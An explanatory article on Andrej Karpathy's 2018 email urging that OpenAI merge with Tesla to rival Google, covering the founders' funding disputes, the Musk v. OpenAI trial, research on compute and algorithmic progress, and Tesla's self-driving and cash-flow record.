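# Andrej Karpathy's 2018 email arguing that OpenAI needed Tesla to compete with Google

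## What did the email say, and how did it come to be written and published?

On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at the carmaker Tesla, emailed his boss, Elon Musk, about OpenAI, the research laboratory that both men had helped to start. Karpathy argued that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete with Google, and that its most promising option was to attach itself to Tesla and use the carmaker's income to fund its work. A few hours later Musk forwarded the email to two of OpenAI's leaders, with a note calling Tesla the only path. OpenAI stayed independent, and Musk left its board that February. OpenAI published the email in March 2024, days after Musk sued it. Karpathy gave rough dates for his predictions, so readers can now check them against events.

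### OpenAI before the email

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, and they were thinking about Google from the start. Altman had written to Musk that May that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence). Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and also had its own, Google Brain. Musk wanted OpenAI to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. Donations fell far short of that amount. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) reported that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

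By 2017 the founders had decided that they needed far more than that. Their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Experiments with the video game Dota 2 had persuaded them that AGI would take much more compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. In July 2017 Sutskever, who led the research, told Musk that OpenAI had to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that he saw reason to think the hardware for AGI would eventually cost less than $10 billion.

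Musk and the others agreed that a for-profit company was the next step, but fell out over who would control it. According to OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that these terms would open a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the two made a firm commitment to stay.

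According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk then spent the autumn of 2017 trying to convince the others that a merger with Tesla was the only way to pursue the mission. OpenAI wrote the post as a defendant, so its account may be biased in its own favour. The post includes notes that Brockman made on 6 November 2017, in which Musk predicts that donors will "run to the hills" when they see a figure of $10 billion, and boasts that he could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week. The Tesla plan was therefore about three months old when Karpathy argued for it in writing.

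Karpathy had worked at both OpenAI and Tesla. Fortune (2022), reporting his departure from Tesla, described him as a founding member of OpenAI. Early in 2017, Musk asked OpenAI for help with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, and Karpathy was one of four people at OpenAI who spent significant time on it. Musk then hired him at Tesla.

In January 2018 OpenAI was still considering one other way of raising money, an initial coin offering, in which an organisation sells newly created digital tokens to the public. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed to a $10 billion offering in the middle of the month and said that it solved the long-term funding problem. On 21 January Altman warned him that members of OpenAI's safety team had a lot of concerns about it, and by 31 January the idea had been dropped.

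### 31 January 2018 by the clock

At 1:20 p.m., Karpathy sent Musk a chart someone had made of paper submissions to ICLR by institution. ICLR, a leading conference on deep learning (the neural-network approach behind modern AI), had just announced its decisions on papers. Google had 83 submissions, followed by Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT with 20 to 30 each. Karpathy cautioned that the count was an imperfect measure because some companies care less about publishing than others.

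Musk drew a much more drastic conclusion from it. At 2:02 that afternoon he wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He refused to back the coin offering, which he thought would ruin the credibility of everyone involved. The only paths he could think of were a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, "Perhaps both simultaneously." If nothing changed, he would cut his own involvement to almost nothing. In the timeline of its December 2024 post, OpenAI describes Musk's position that month as being that it would certainly fail "unless we merged into Tesla", but his message also included the option of a bigger OpenAI with more donations and a stronger board.

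Five minutes later he forwarded the message to Karpathy and asked, "What do you think makes sense?"

Brockman answered Musk at 10:56 that night. He agreed that OpenAI had to change course, but the change he wanted was "a major expansion of OpenAI". He reported that wealthy people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing, and mentioned that Altman was working on a way to raise money without a public offering. Over the next three years, he wrote, OpenAI had to build custom AI hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team in the field. He wanted to grow the staff from 100 at the end of 2018 to 900 at the end of 2020. He wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit because he considered the moral high ground its biggest tool. He did not accept the chart's use of papers as a measure of OpenAI's work, because OpenAI did not encourage its researchers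 to write them.

Karpathy's email to Musk followed at 11:54 p.m. Karpathy is not among the visible recipients of Brockman's reply, and nothing in his email responds to it. Musk had two proposals by midnight and quickly chose Karpathy's, forwarding it to Sutskever and Brockman at 3:52 a.m.

### The argument of the email

Karpathy began with the cost of research. He put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, excluding compute, and guessed that they had since grown to about half a billion dollars a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had earned about $20 billion in 2016. On those figures, even if DeepMind brought in no revenue, it would cost Alphabet only 2.5 percent of a year's profit. Google also had Google Brain, a cloud business, and its own AI software (TensorFlow) and chips (TPUs), and Karpathy estimated that it produced about a third of all research in the field.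 The numbers support him on this point, since all the donations OpenAI ever reported come to roughly half of what DeepMind spent in 2016 alone.

Karpathy then said he strongly suspected that compute would be "necessary (and possibly even sufficient)" to reach AGI, and the rest of his argument depends on this claim. The core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, he wrote, and progress had come from computers, data and infrastructure. In his view, a new algorithm gave its inventor little protection, because any competitor could read the paper and re-implement the idea almost at once, and it achieved little without scale anyway.

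Karpathy therefore concluded that OpenAI might be making things worse by publishing its research. He thought its funding model could not reach the scale needed to compete seriously with Google, which he described as an $800 billion company. Google could copy each advance and run it on far more machines, so OpenAI would in effect be doing research for Google "for free".

Karpathy granted that turning OpenAI into a business would "likely bring in a lot of investment" with the team it had. But he objected that building a product from scratch would take a long time and draw attention away from research, that it was unclear whether a company could ever catch up to Google's scale, and that investors might push it in the wrong directions.

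The remaining possibility was a partner with money. Karpathy wrote that "the most promising option I can think of, as I mentioned earlier," was for OpenAI to attach to Tesla "as its cash cow". The phrase "as I mentioned earlier" indicates that he and Musk had discussed the idea before. He also considered Apple and Amazon but thought both would fail because of "incompatible company DNA", a phrase he did not explain. He did not mention Microsoft, which later became OpenAI's main backer.

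Karpathy compared the plan for Tesla to a two-stage rocket. Tesla had already built the first stage, which consisted of the supply chain for the Model 3, its new mass-market car, and the car's onboard computer and permanent internet connection. The second stage would be full self-driving, which Tesla would develop by training neural networks on a large scale. OpenAI's expertise could speed up this work. Karpathy expected a working system in about two to three years, between early 2020 and early 2021. Tesla could then "sell a lot of cars/trucks", and its growth would pay for AI research "at the appropriate scale".

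Karpathy wrote that success could raise Tesla's market capitalisation, the total value of its shares, to "high O(~100K)", but he gave no unit. Engineers use O( ) loosely to mean "on the order of". He was probably counting in millions of dollars, as company accounts often do, which would make 100K equal to $100 billion and "high" several hundred billion. This reading is uncertain because he counted in billions elsewhere in the email. He also wrote that Tesla would "use that revenue" to fund the research, but market capitalisation is not revenue, and a company cannot spend it. Tesla could sell new shares at a high price or spend its profit from cars, and Karpathy did not say which he was relying on.

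He closed by saying that he could see nothing else with the potential to reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade". A decade from the day he wrote the email ends on 31 January 2028.

### What Karpathy claimed and what Musk added

When Musk forwarded the email, he wrote that "Andrej is exactly right" and that, in his opinion and Karpathy's, Tesla was "the only path" with any hope of rivalling Google. He still thought the chance of becoming a counterweight was small, but added that it "just isn't zero."

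Karpathy and Musk made similar but not identical claims. Karpathy ranked Tesla first among the options he could think of, and conceded that a for-profit OpenAI would probably attract plenty of money. His last line comes close to calling Tesla the only option, but it is limited to what he could foresee and to capital on Google's scale. Musk left out the ranking and said that he and Karpathy both considered Tesla "the only path". He added that even Tesla would probably fall short, whereas Karpathy gave no odds. Musk had also shifted considerably from fourteen hours earlier, when he named two paths. He now dropped the one that Brockman had just argued for.

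Karpathy worked for Musk and was answering a question from him. The question was attached to a message in which Musk had already declared OpenAI doomed and proposed a bigger AI effort at Tesla. In his note, Musk presents the email as a second opinion that happens to match his own, but it was much less independent than that. This doesn't make Karpathy's reasoning wrong, and most of it can be tested without knowing who wrote it.

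### Why OpenAI's leaders said no

Brockman and Sutskever accepted the need for scale. Brockman's plan included a massive data centre, and Sutskever had been asking Musk for more hardware since the previous summer. They disagreed about where the money should come from and what they would have to give up to get it.

The main objection to joining Tesla was control. Musk's co-founders had refused to let him control a for-profit OpenAI because, according to OpenAI's account in March 2024, they thought it was against the mission for any one person to have absolute control. Moving into a company that Musk already ran would hardly have solved that problem. In Brockman's notes from November 2017, Sutskever does not want Tesla to be the only strategy and worries about getting locked in. Altman sounds more relaxed and can imagine a workable arrangement, subject to how dependent it would make OpenAI.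 Brockman concluded that he and Sutskever would most like a for-profit with a suitable control structure, but "we prefer the non-profit to tesla".

They also worried about Tesla's shareholders. Sutskever and Brockman had raised this in their September 2017 letter, when discussing the possible purchase of the chip company Cerebras through Tesla. They wrote that Tesla's duty to maximise returns to its shareholders did not align with OpenAI's mission. The same objection applies more strongly to a merger, and Karpathy did not address it in his email. He had warned that investors in a for-profit OpenAI might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions, but Tesla was a listed company whose investors could do the same.

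OpenAI wrote in its December 2024 post that Musk's proposal came with an immediate budget of a billion dollars, which would then grow exponentially, but that the team did not want to work at Tesla. OpenAI gave this account years later, during a lawsuit. If it is accurate, the team's reluctance was a serious practical obstacle, because Karpathy's second stage depended on their expertise.

Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff on 20 February 2018. He told them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions a year, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla.

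### Publication and authorship

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman at the end of February 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission. OpenAI responded on 5 March by publishing some of Musk's old correspondence, including Karpathy's email, to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company or a merger with Tesla. It blacked out Karpathy's name. A copy that the GitHub user sdan (2024) made the next day has gaps where the name belongs and where Karpathy had set out DeepMind's costs.

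Knight (2024), in *OpenAI Was Born Amidst Fear and Drama*, a newsletter for Wired, attributed the email to an "unnamed outside party" and reported that AI software and some commentators on Twitter had concluded that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote it. They were wrong, and the visible text should have made them doubt it. The writer says that "we could sell a lot of cars/trucks" and that "we" could increase Tesla's market value, which the head of a Google laboratory would be unlikely to say. Knight also credited the email with originating the Tesla idea, but if OpenAI's later account is right, Musk had been pushing it since the autumn.

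Some of the guesses relied on the size of the redactions. If a black box covers each hidden word separately, its width shows roughly how long the word is, and a language model can look for words that fit. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) linked to early results of this kind that same month, in *Using LLMs to Unredact Text*, but did not say which document they came from. A commenter on his post mentioned "the Elon email", which may mean this one, but OpenAI had published several of those. Knight's report is better evidence that people tried to identify this email's author, since the guess he describes was about forwarded arguments for Google's advantage in AI. He does not say whether the software measured any boxes.

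Karpathy's name became public late in 2024, when the court case made a larger batch of the founders' correspondence public. *OpenAI Email Archives* includes the email with his name and the DeepMind figures restored. In December, OpenAI itself published Brockman's reply of 31 January, leaving the reference to "the ICLR chart Andrej sent" unredacted.

Karpathy was not publicly named as the author for months, which made it easy to confuse him with Musk, who had forwarded the email. Fortune (2024) correctly attributed the "only path" line to Musk, since it comes from his forwarding note. The phrase "cash cow", the rocket analogy and the two-to-three-year timeline are all Karpathy's, and any account that attributes them to Musk is wrong.

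### The trial

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury in his opening statement that the defendants "stole a charity". Musk testified that he had given $38 million of "essentially free funding" to what became an $800 billion company. The Tesla proposal was hard to reconcile with this argument. In a pretrial filing, which OpenAI excerpted in January 2026, Musk's lawyers described it only as "collaborating with an existing company", one of "numerous ideas" from 2017, and stressed his insistence that any new entity support the nonprofit's mission.

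The email was easier for OpenAI to use. The company listed the rejected merger alongside Musk's demand for full control as evidence that he had left because he could not run OpenAI and had never objected to profit as such. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued in court that Musk himself had proposed a for-profit structure provided he kept control, that his donations had come without conditions, and that OpenAI had to restructure to keep up in an expensive race with Google DeepMind. The last argument is close to what Karpathy had told Musk in 2018.

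On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld the verdict. The jurors had answered only the questions about the time limit, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, and they were never asked whether Karpathy had been right about Tesla and Google. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and, as the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported, said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

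## Was the email right that computing power decides who can compete?

Karpathy thought OpenAI could not keep up because Google could easily afford its research, owned far more compute and could copy whatever OpenAI published. His figures for Google's costs hold up well. Later research supports his view that compute is necessary, but not his suspicion that it might be enough by itself. OpenAI could also copy what Google published.

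### What DeepMind cost its owner

DeepMind filed its own accounts in Britain, so its spending was public. According to Business Insider India's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* (2018), its expenses were £164 million in 2016, or $213 million at the October 2018 exchange rate. Karpathy's figure of $250 million was a little high. His guess of half a billion dollars a year for early 2018 was a good one, given that DeepMind's 2017 accounts, which showed expenses of £333.8 million ($433 million), only came out that October. For 2018, Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* reported revenue of £102.8 million and a loss of £470.2 million, which imply costs of roughly $700 million.

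The profit figures below come from the annual report of Alphabet (2018), and the shares follow from them.

| Year | DeepMind's costs | Alphabet's net income | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $213 million | $19.5 billion | 1.1% |
| 2017 | $433 million | $12.7 billion | 3.4% |
| 2018 | about $700 million | $30.7 billion | about 2.3% |

Karpathy's numbers work out to 2.5 percent, which is within this range. The share peaked in 2017 partly because Alphabet's net income fell by a third that year, although its operating income rose. DeepMind had some revenue, but Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reported that in 2016 all of it came from work for other parts of Alphabet. That revenue therefore did not reduce the laboratory's cost to the group.

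Karpathy was less accurate when he wrote that the 2016 figure excluded compute. The accounts included a £41.1 million management fee, which Quartz reported was for property and running DeepMind's computer systems. The total therefore included at least some computing, though the fee does not show whether Google charged DeepMind the full price of its machines.

OpenAI spent far less than DeepMind. According to its tax filing for 2017, OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its total spending that year. DeepMind spent more than $250 million on staff alone.

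### The hardware gap

The gap in hardware was wider still. Sutskever asked Musk for more graphics processors (GPUs) in July 2017, and estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000, against OpenAI's 600. He was guessing about a competitor, but he had worked at Google. He asked for 4,400 more GPUs, which he said would cost no more than $12 million, or about $2,700 each. At that price, 100,000 GPUs would have cost around $270 million, roughly twice all the donations OpenAI ever reported. Karpathy was right that the nonprofit could not pay for that many.

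Sutskever's $10 billion ceiling for the hardware behind AGI now looks very low. Alphabet spent $25.1 billion on data centres, offices and other assets in 2018, so even then $10 billion was less than five months of its capital spending. In October 2025 Alphabet told investors to expect capital spending of $91 billion to $93 billion for that year. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on training data and related costs, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. None of this spending has produced AGI as OpenAI defines it, so either the hardware costs far more than Sutskever expected, or AGI also requires something besides hardware.

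In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that "we lack key ideas" and that big clusters mattered less than the people who produce such ideas. By June 2017 he was much closer to Karpathy's later view. He attributed 95 percent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly, and explained that researchers had only recently learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of GPUs. Before that, a large cluster let Google run more experiments than a university could, but not bigger ones.

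Even so, Sutskever's July email listed several unsolved problems, such as how to build a system that can apply what it knows in an unfamiliar situation. He compared AI to particle physics, where researchers need a large enough accelerator to make progress but still have to do the physics themselves. He thought researchers would find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware to finish an experiment in seven to ten days. This is a more careful claim than Karpathy's "possibly even sufficient", because researchers would still have to discover those algorithms. Sutskever was too optimistic about timing, however. He expected that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI would consistently win programming competitions, and neither had happened by July 2020.

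### How much of the progress came from compute?

Researchers measure the value of a better algorithm by the compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same score as an old one with half the training compute, it counts as a twofold gain, and a laboratory that adopts it has in effect doubled its computing power.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts how well a model will do from its size and its training data:

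L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's error when predicting text, N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain however large the model. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. Ho and colleagues let N and D count for more each year, as if they were growing without using more compute, and estimated the growth rate that best fitted the recorded scores. They found that the compute needed for a given score had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

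That is fast, but growth in compute contributed even more. Compute accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the gains, according to a summary of the Epoch AI study *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

The weakness of this method is that it attributes to algorithms any progress that compute doesn't explain. It also assumes that a good idea is worth the same to a small laboratory as to a large one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the method to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after counting labour and capital. The paper rejects the assumption that laboratories benefit equally, because algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs.

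The evidence for that comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues. They trained small language models using the LSTM, the standard design before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, and when they extended the trend to the training budgets of 2023, it came to 352 times. A better balance between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all the other changes they counted contributed only 2.6. Multiplied together, these make an efficiency gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the Transformer and the rebalancing account for 88 percent of it.

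This result counts against Karpathy's claim that the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s. Google researchers had published the Transformer in June 2017, seven months before his email, and it was by far the most valuable change that Gundlach and colleagues measured. A test Karpathy ran later also counts against the claim. Ho and colleagues recount that in 2022 he rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and cut its error rate by 60 percent by updating the training techniques, without changing its size. But he had also written that algorithmic advances are "inert without the scale", and the LSTM experiments support that view. A laboratory with little compute would have gained much less from the Transformer than Google could.

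The figure of 3,360 is shaky because, as Epoch AI points out, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude and ran no experiments on better training data. Patel and Han ran such experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models on different combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data contributed a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. Karpathy had named "compute, data, infrastructure" as the drivers of progress, so this result fits his email better than it would if the question were only compute versus algorithms. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that much of the work on recipes made huge training runs possible, a benefit their measure does not capture.

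The most direct evidence on who can compete comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They compared the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They split the differences between models into the effects of compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's private methods, and factors specific to each model. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The compute used for the top models had grown about 5,000-fold, while shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. They conclude that no company is likely to stay in the lead without better access to compute than its rivals.

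A small laboratory can still have good ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. But a small laboratory lacks the means to use its ideas at full scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that it may not recognise the best ones, because an idea that works well at scale can look unimpressive in a small test.

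So Karpathy was right that a laboratory needs a lot of compute to compete at the frontier. None of these studies shows, or could show, that compute is sufficient for AGI, because they measure how past models scored on existing tests. There is also some evidence that compute is not sufficient. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. The estimates of Gundlach and colleagues imply that a developer still using the methods of 2012 would have needed thousands of times more compute to match the models of 2023, which is more than anyone could have bought.

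### Who copied whom?

Karpathy worried about Google copying OpenAI, but in the best-known case of copying from those years, OpenAI copied Google. It built its GPT models on the Transformer from Google's paper and paid Google nothing for the idea. The first GPT (the T stands for "transformer") came out in June 2018. OpenAI had not planned its future around language. On the night of Karpathy's email, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's "credible path" was self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing against one another. By December 2018 Altman was reporting fast progress on language and hoping for "a good dialogue bot" the next year.

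If anyone can re-implement a published idea almost at once, a small laboratory can copy Google as easily as Google can copy it. The laboratory still needs the compute to use the idea, but it doesn't also have to match Google's research budget. Karpathy's point about copying gave OpenAI a good reason to publish less, but it was weak support for the claim that OpenAI could never catch up.

OpenAI's leaders had considered publishing less well before Karpathy raised the idea. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk and the others that it would make sense to become less open as AGI came closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup". A draft of OpenAI's charter from April 2018, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, predicted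 that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. It did not give competition as a reason, as Karpathy had. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and compute, citing both competition and safety. Google became more secretive too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

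Secrecy only partly protects a lead. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers get far more out of their compute than others, so private methods are worth something. But other companies can learn from a finished model without reading a paper about it, for instance by training a smaller model on its answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute.

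How long a lead lasts depends on how quickly the cost of a given level of ability falls, and nobody knows that well. Several estimates say it halves every six to eight months, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that they only seem to agree, because some measure the cost of training a model and others the cost of running it. Epoch AI's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's current model in about a year. Across the plausible range, it would take between seven months and a little over three years. By then the leader would have a better model, so the follower would still need money for more compute to catch up.

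## Did Tesla become the source of money and AI research that the email expected?

Karpathy's plan depended on full self-driving to increase Tesla's car sales, which would pay for AI research. Tesla did sell far more cars, but they still needed human drivers, and the company had much less spare cash than frontier AI came to cost. Musk at first meant to build AGI at Tesla, then started a separate company to do it.

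### The self-driving record

Karpathy expected a working system between early 2020 and early 2021. Musk promised even faster progress, declaring in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the streets within a year, as Kahn (2022) recalled in *Tesla's A.I. boss is out*. By early 2021, Tesla had a test version, which it had released to a small group of customers in October 2020. They had to watch the road and be ready to take over. Karpathy left in July 2022 with the problem unsolved. By then, according to Kahn, other companies were running driverless taxis in one neighbourhood of Phoenix and, in the small hours, in parts of San Francisco. Driverless cars therefore worked in a few places soon after Karpathy's date, but nobody was selling one that could drive itself everywhere.

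Tesla calls its current software FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving. Tesla reported in the *Form 8-K* (2025) for its 2024 results that customers had driven more than three billion miles with it. In a footnote, Tesla warned that the software needs an active driver and "does not make the vehicle autonomous", and it repeated the warning eighteen months later in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Even so, the software sells well. Tesla had 1.48 million active subscriptions in mid-2026, including customers who had paid up front, and more than 55 percent of its new cars in North America came with one. The Netherlands approved the supervised version in April 2026, and Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium followed.

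Tesla's robotaxi service began in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the company launched unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April 2026. Tesla added Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, but still put a safety driver in every car in the San Francisco Bay Area. Bonk (2026) reported only in August, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, that the fleet in Austin, where the service started, seemed to be running fully autonomously.

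The service has grown quickly since then and now has about 1,300 vehicles. Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*) and its ten-millionth "autonomous" mile on 2 December. Kothari points out that Tesla did not explain whether the second figure includes supervised driving, so the two may not be comparable.

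Karpathy had hoped that self-driving would pay for a rival to Google, but Google's sister company Waymo is ahead of Tesla in self-driving too. Waymo had driven more than 200 million autonomous miles by August. In October, Tesla's robotaxis covered more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week, and Musk declared victory, but Lambert (2026) calculated in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving seven times as far nationally.

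His plan also depended on selling cars to the public, and a robotaxi fleet of this size adds little to Tesla's sales. Tesla now aims to allow unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027, more than six years after the end of Karpathy's range. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that only owners who add their cars to the robotaxi fleet will get it, and only inside the fleet's service areas. A few buyers may get a driverless car sooner. In November 2026 Tesla began selling the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, to "select customers", according to AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026).

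### Growth came first

Tesla sold "a lot of cars/trucks", as Karpathy had hoped, without waiting for self-driving. Its deliveries rose from about 500,000 in 2020 to 1.81 million in 2023, and its revenue tripled to $96.8 billion. Deliveries then slipped in 2024, and Just Auto reported that revenue from cars fell by 10 percent in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Tesla delivered 25 percent more cars than a year earlier.

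The share price rose even faster. Tesla was worth about $60 billion when Karpathy wrote his email. Its market capitalisation passed $100 billion in January 2020 and $1 trillion in October 2021, almost four years before its first robotaxi ride. Stumpf's *Tesla And SpaceX Aren't Merging After All* puts it at $1.62 trillion at the close on 4 December 2026. The shares fell by about 12 percent on the next trading day, which would put the company's value near $1.4 trillion. If Karpathy meant several hundred billion dollars, he guessed too low, and Tesla reached that value without full self-driving or a partnership with OpenAI, both of which he thought it needed.

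The prospect of self-driving probably did help Tesla's valuation, though. In January 2026, the LexisNexis news report *Tesla invests $2 billion in Musk's xAI* described Musk's plan to turn Tesla from a carmaker into an AI company as key to its valuation, then about $1.5 trillion. Investors have been buying Tesla shares on the expectation of self-driving cars and robots that it has yet to deliver in large numbers. Karpathy was right that self-driving could make Tesla very valuable, but he hadn't foreseen that this could happen while the cars still needed drivers.

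### How much cash did Tesla have to spare?

Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, is the closest measure of what Tesla could have given a research laboratory from its own earnings.

| Year | Tesla's free cash flow |
|---|---|
| 2018 | about zero |
| 2019 | $1.1 billion |
| 2020 | $2.8 billion |
| 2021 | $5.0 billion |
| 2022 | $7.6 billion |
| 2023 | $4.4 billion |
| 2024 | $3.6 billion |
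| 2025 | $6.2 billion |

The total is about $31 billion. Over the same eight years OpenAI raised roughly $60 billion, including money that Microsoft had promised, so Tesla could have covered about half of that by giving OpenAI all its spare cash. The $31 billion would have paid for only about four months of the capital spending that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned for 2025.

Timing was also a problem. Tesla had no free cash flow in 2018 to cover the billion dollars that Musk had reportedly offered as an immediate budget, and a budget of that size would have taken nearly all of its free cash flow in 2019. The company would have had to borrow, sell shares or build less while it was struggling to produce the Model 3.

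Free cash flow understates what Tesla could have spent on AI, because it is calculated after subtracting spending on factories and equipment, which came to $37 billion from 2020 to 2024. Tesla could have put some of that money into AI, but it needed the factories to make the cars that brought in the cash.

A better objection is that Tesla could have sold new shares, as it did in 2020, when it raised about $12 billion. At Tesla's early December 2026 valuation, selling new shares worth less than 4 percent of the company would raise $60 billion, as much as OpenAI raised in eight years. A sale that large would probably lower the share price, though.

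Tesla could probably have found the money from about 2020 onwards, but it would not have been a cash cow, because the money would have come from investors betting on the future of AI. OpenAI got its money from such investors anyway. It could sell them its own shares, and they did not have to buy a car company as well. Tesla could have added access to the stock market and to Musk's many admirers there, but OpenAI would have had to answer to Tesla's shareholders in return.

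Tesla now needs its cash for its own projects. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in January 2026 Musk warned investors to expect $20 billion of capital spending that year, more than double the 2025 figure. In the second quarter, Tesla spent $5.8 billion on new plant and equipment and had negative free cash flow of $1.1 billion. It is paying for factories to make batteries, computer chips and humanoid robots, and for computers to train its AI.

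### Musk's plan for AGI at Tesla

For a time, Musk planned to do AI research at Tesla with or without OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified in 2026 about Musk's farewell meeting with OpenAI staff in February 2018. According to American Bazaar, Achiam recalled Musk telling the 50 to 60 people there that Tesla would soon compete with OpenAI for engineers. Musk seemed determined to pursue AGI quickly because he feared that another company would develop it first and misuse it. Achiam said that Musk snapped and called him a jackass when he described this approach as reckless.

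Brockman testified that Musk told him on leaving OpenAI that he would start an AGI competitor inside Tesla, because OpenAI had a "zero percent chance" and the world needed a counterweight to Google. Brockman also said Musk told him the work would be secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it", according to a courtroom report, *Open AI's direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026). If Brockman remembered this correctly, Musk recognised the conflict with Tesla's shareholders that Karpathy had left out of his email, and planned to hide the work from them.

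Both witnesses had a stake in the outcome. Brockman was a defendant, and Achiam acknowledged that his OpenAI shares were worth more than $10 million. But Musk's reply to an October 2018 question from Gabe Newell, the head of the video game company Valve, supports their main point. Newell asked how involved Musk still was with OpenAI. Musk answered that he had lost confidence in its ability to gather enough resources to counter Google and had "decided to attempt that through Tesla instead". He wrote that Tesla had cash flow "on the order of billions of dollars per year" to build hardware, and at least "a dark horse chance to keep Google honest". PC Gamer's *Thanks to Musk v. Altman lawsuit, it's now public record* quotes the reply in full.

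Musk was counting the cash that Tesla's operations brought in, which was about $2 billion in 2018, but Tesla spent all of it on capital investment for making cars.

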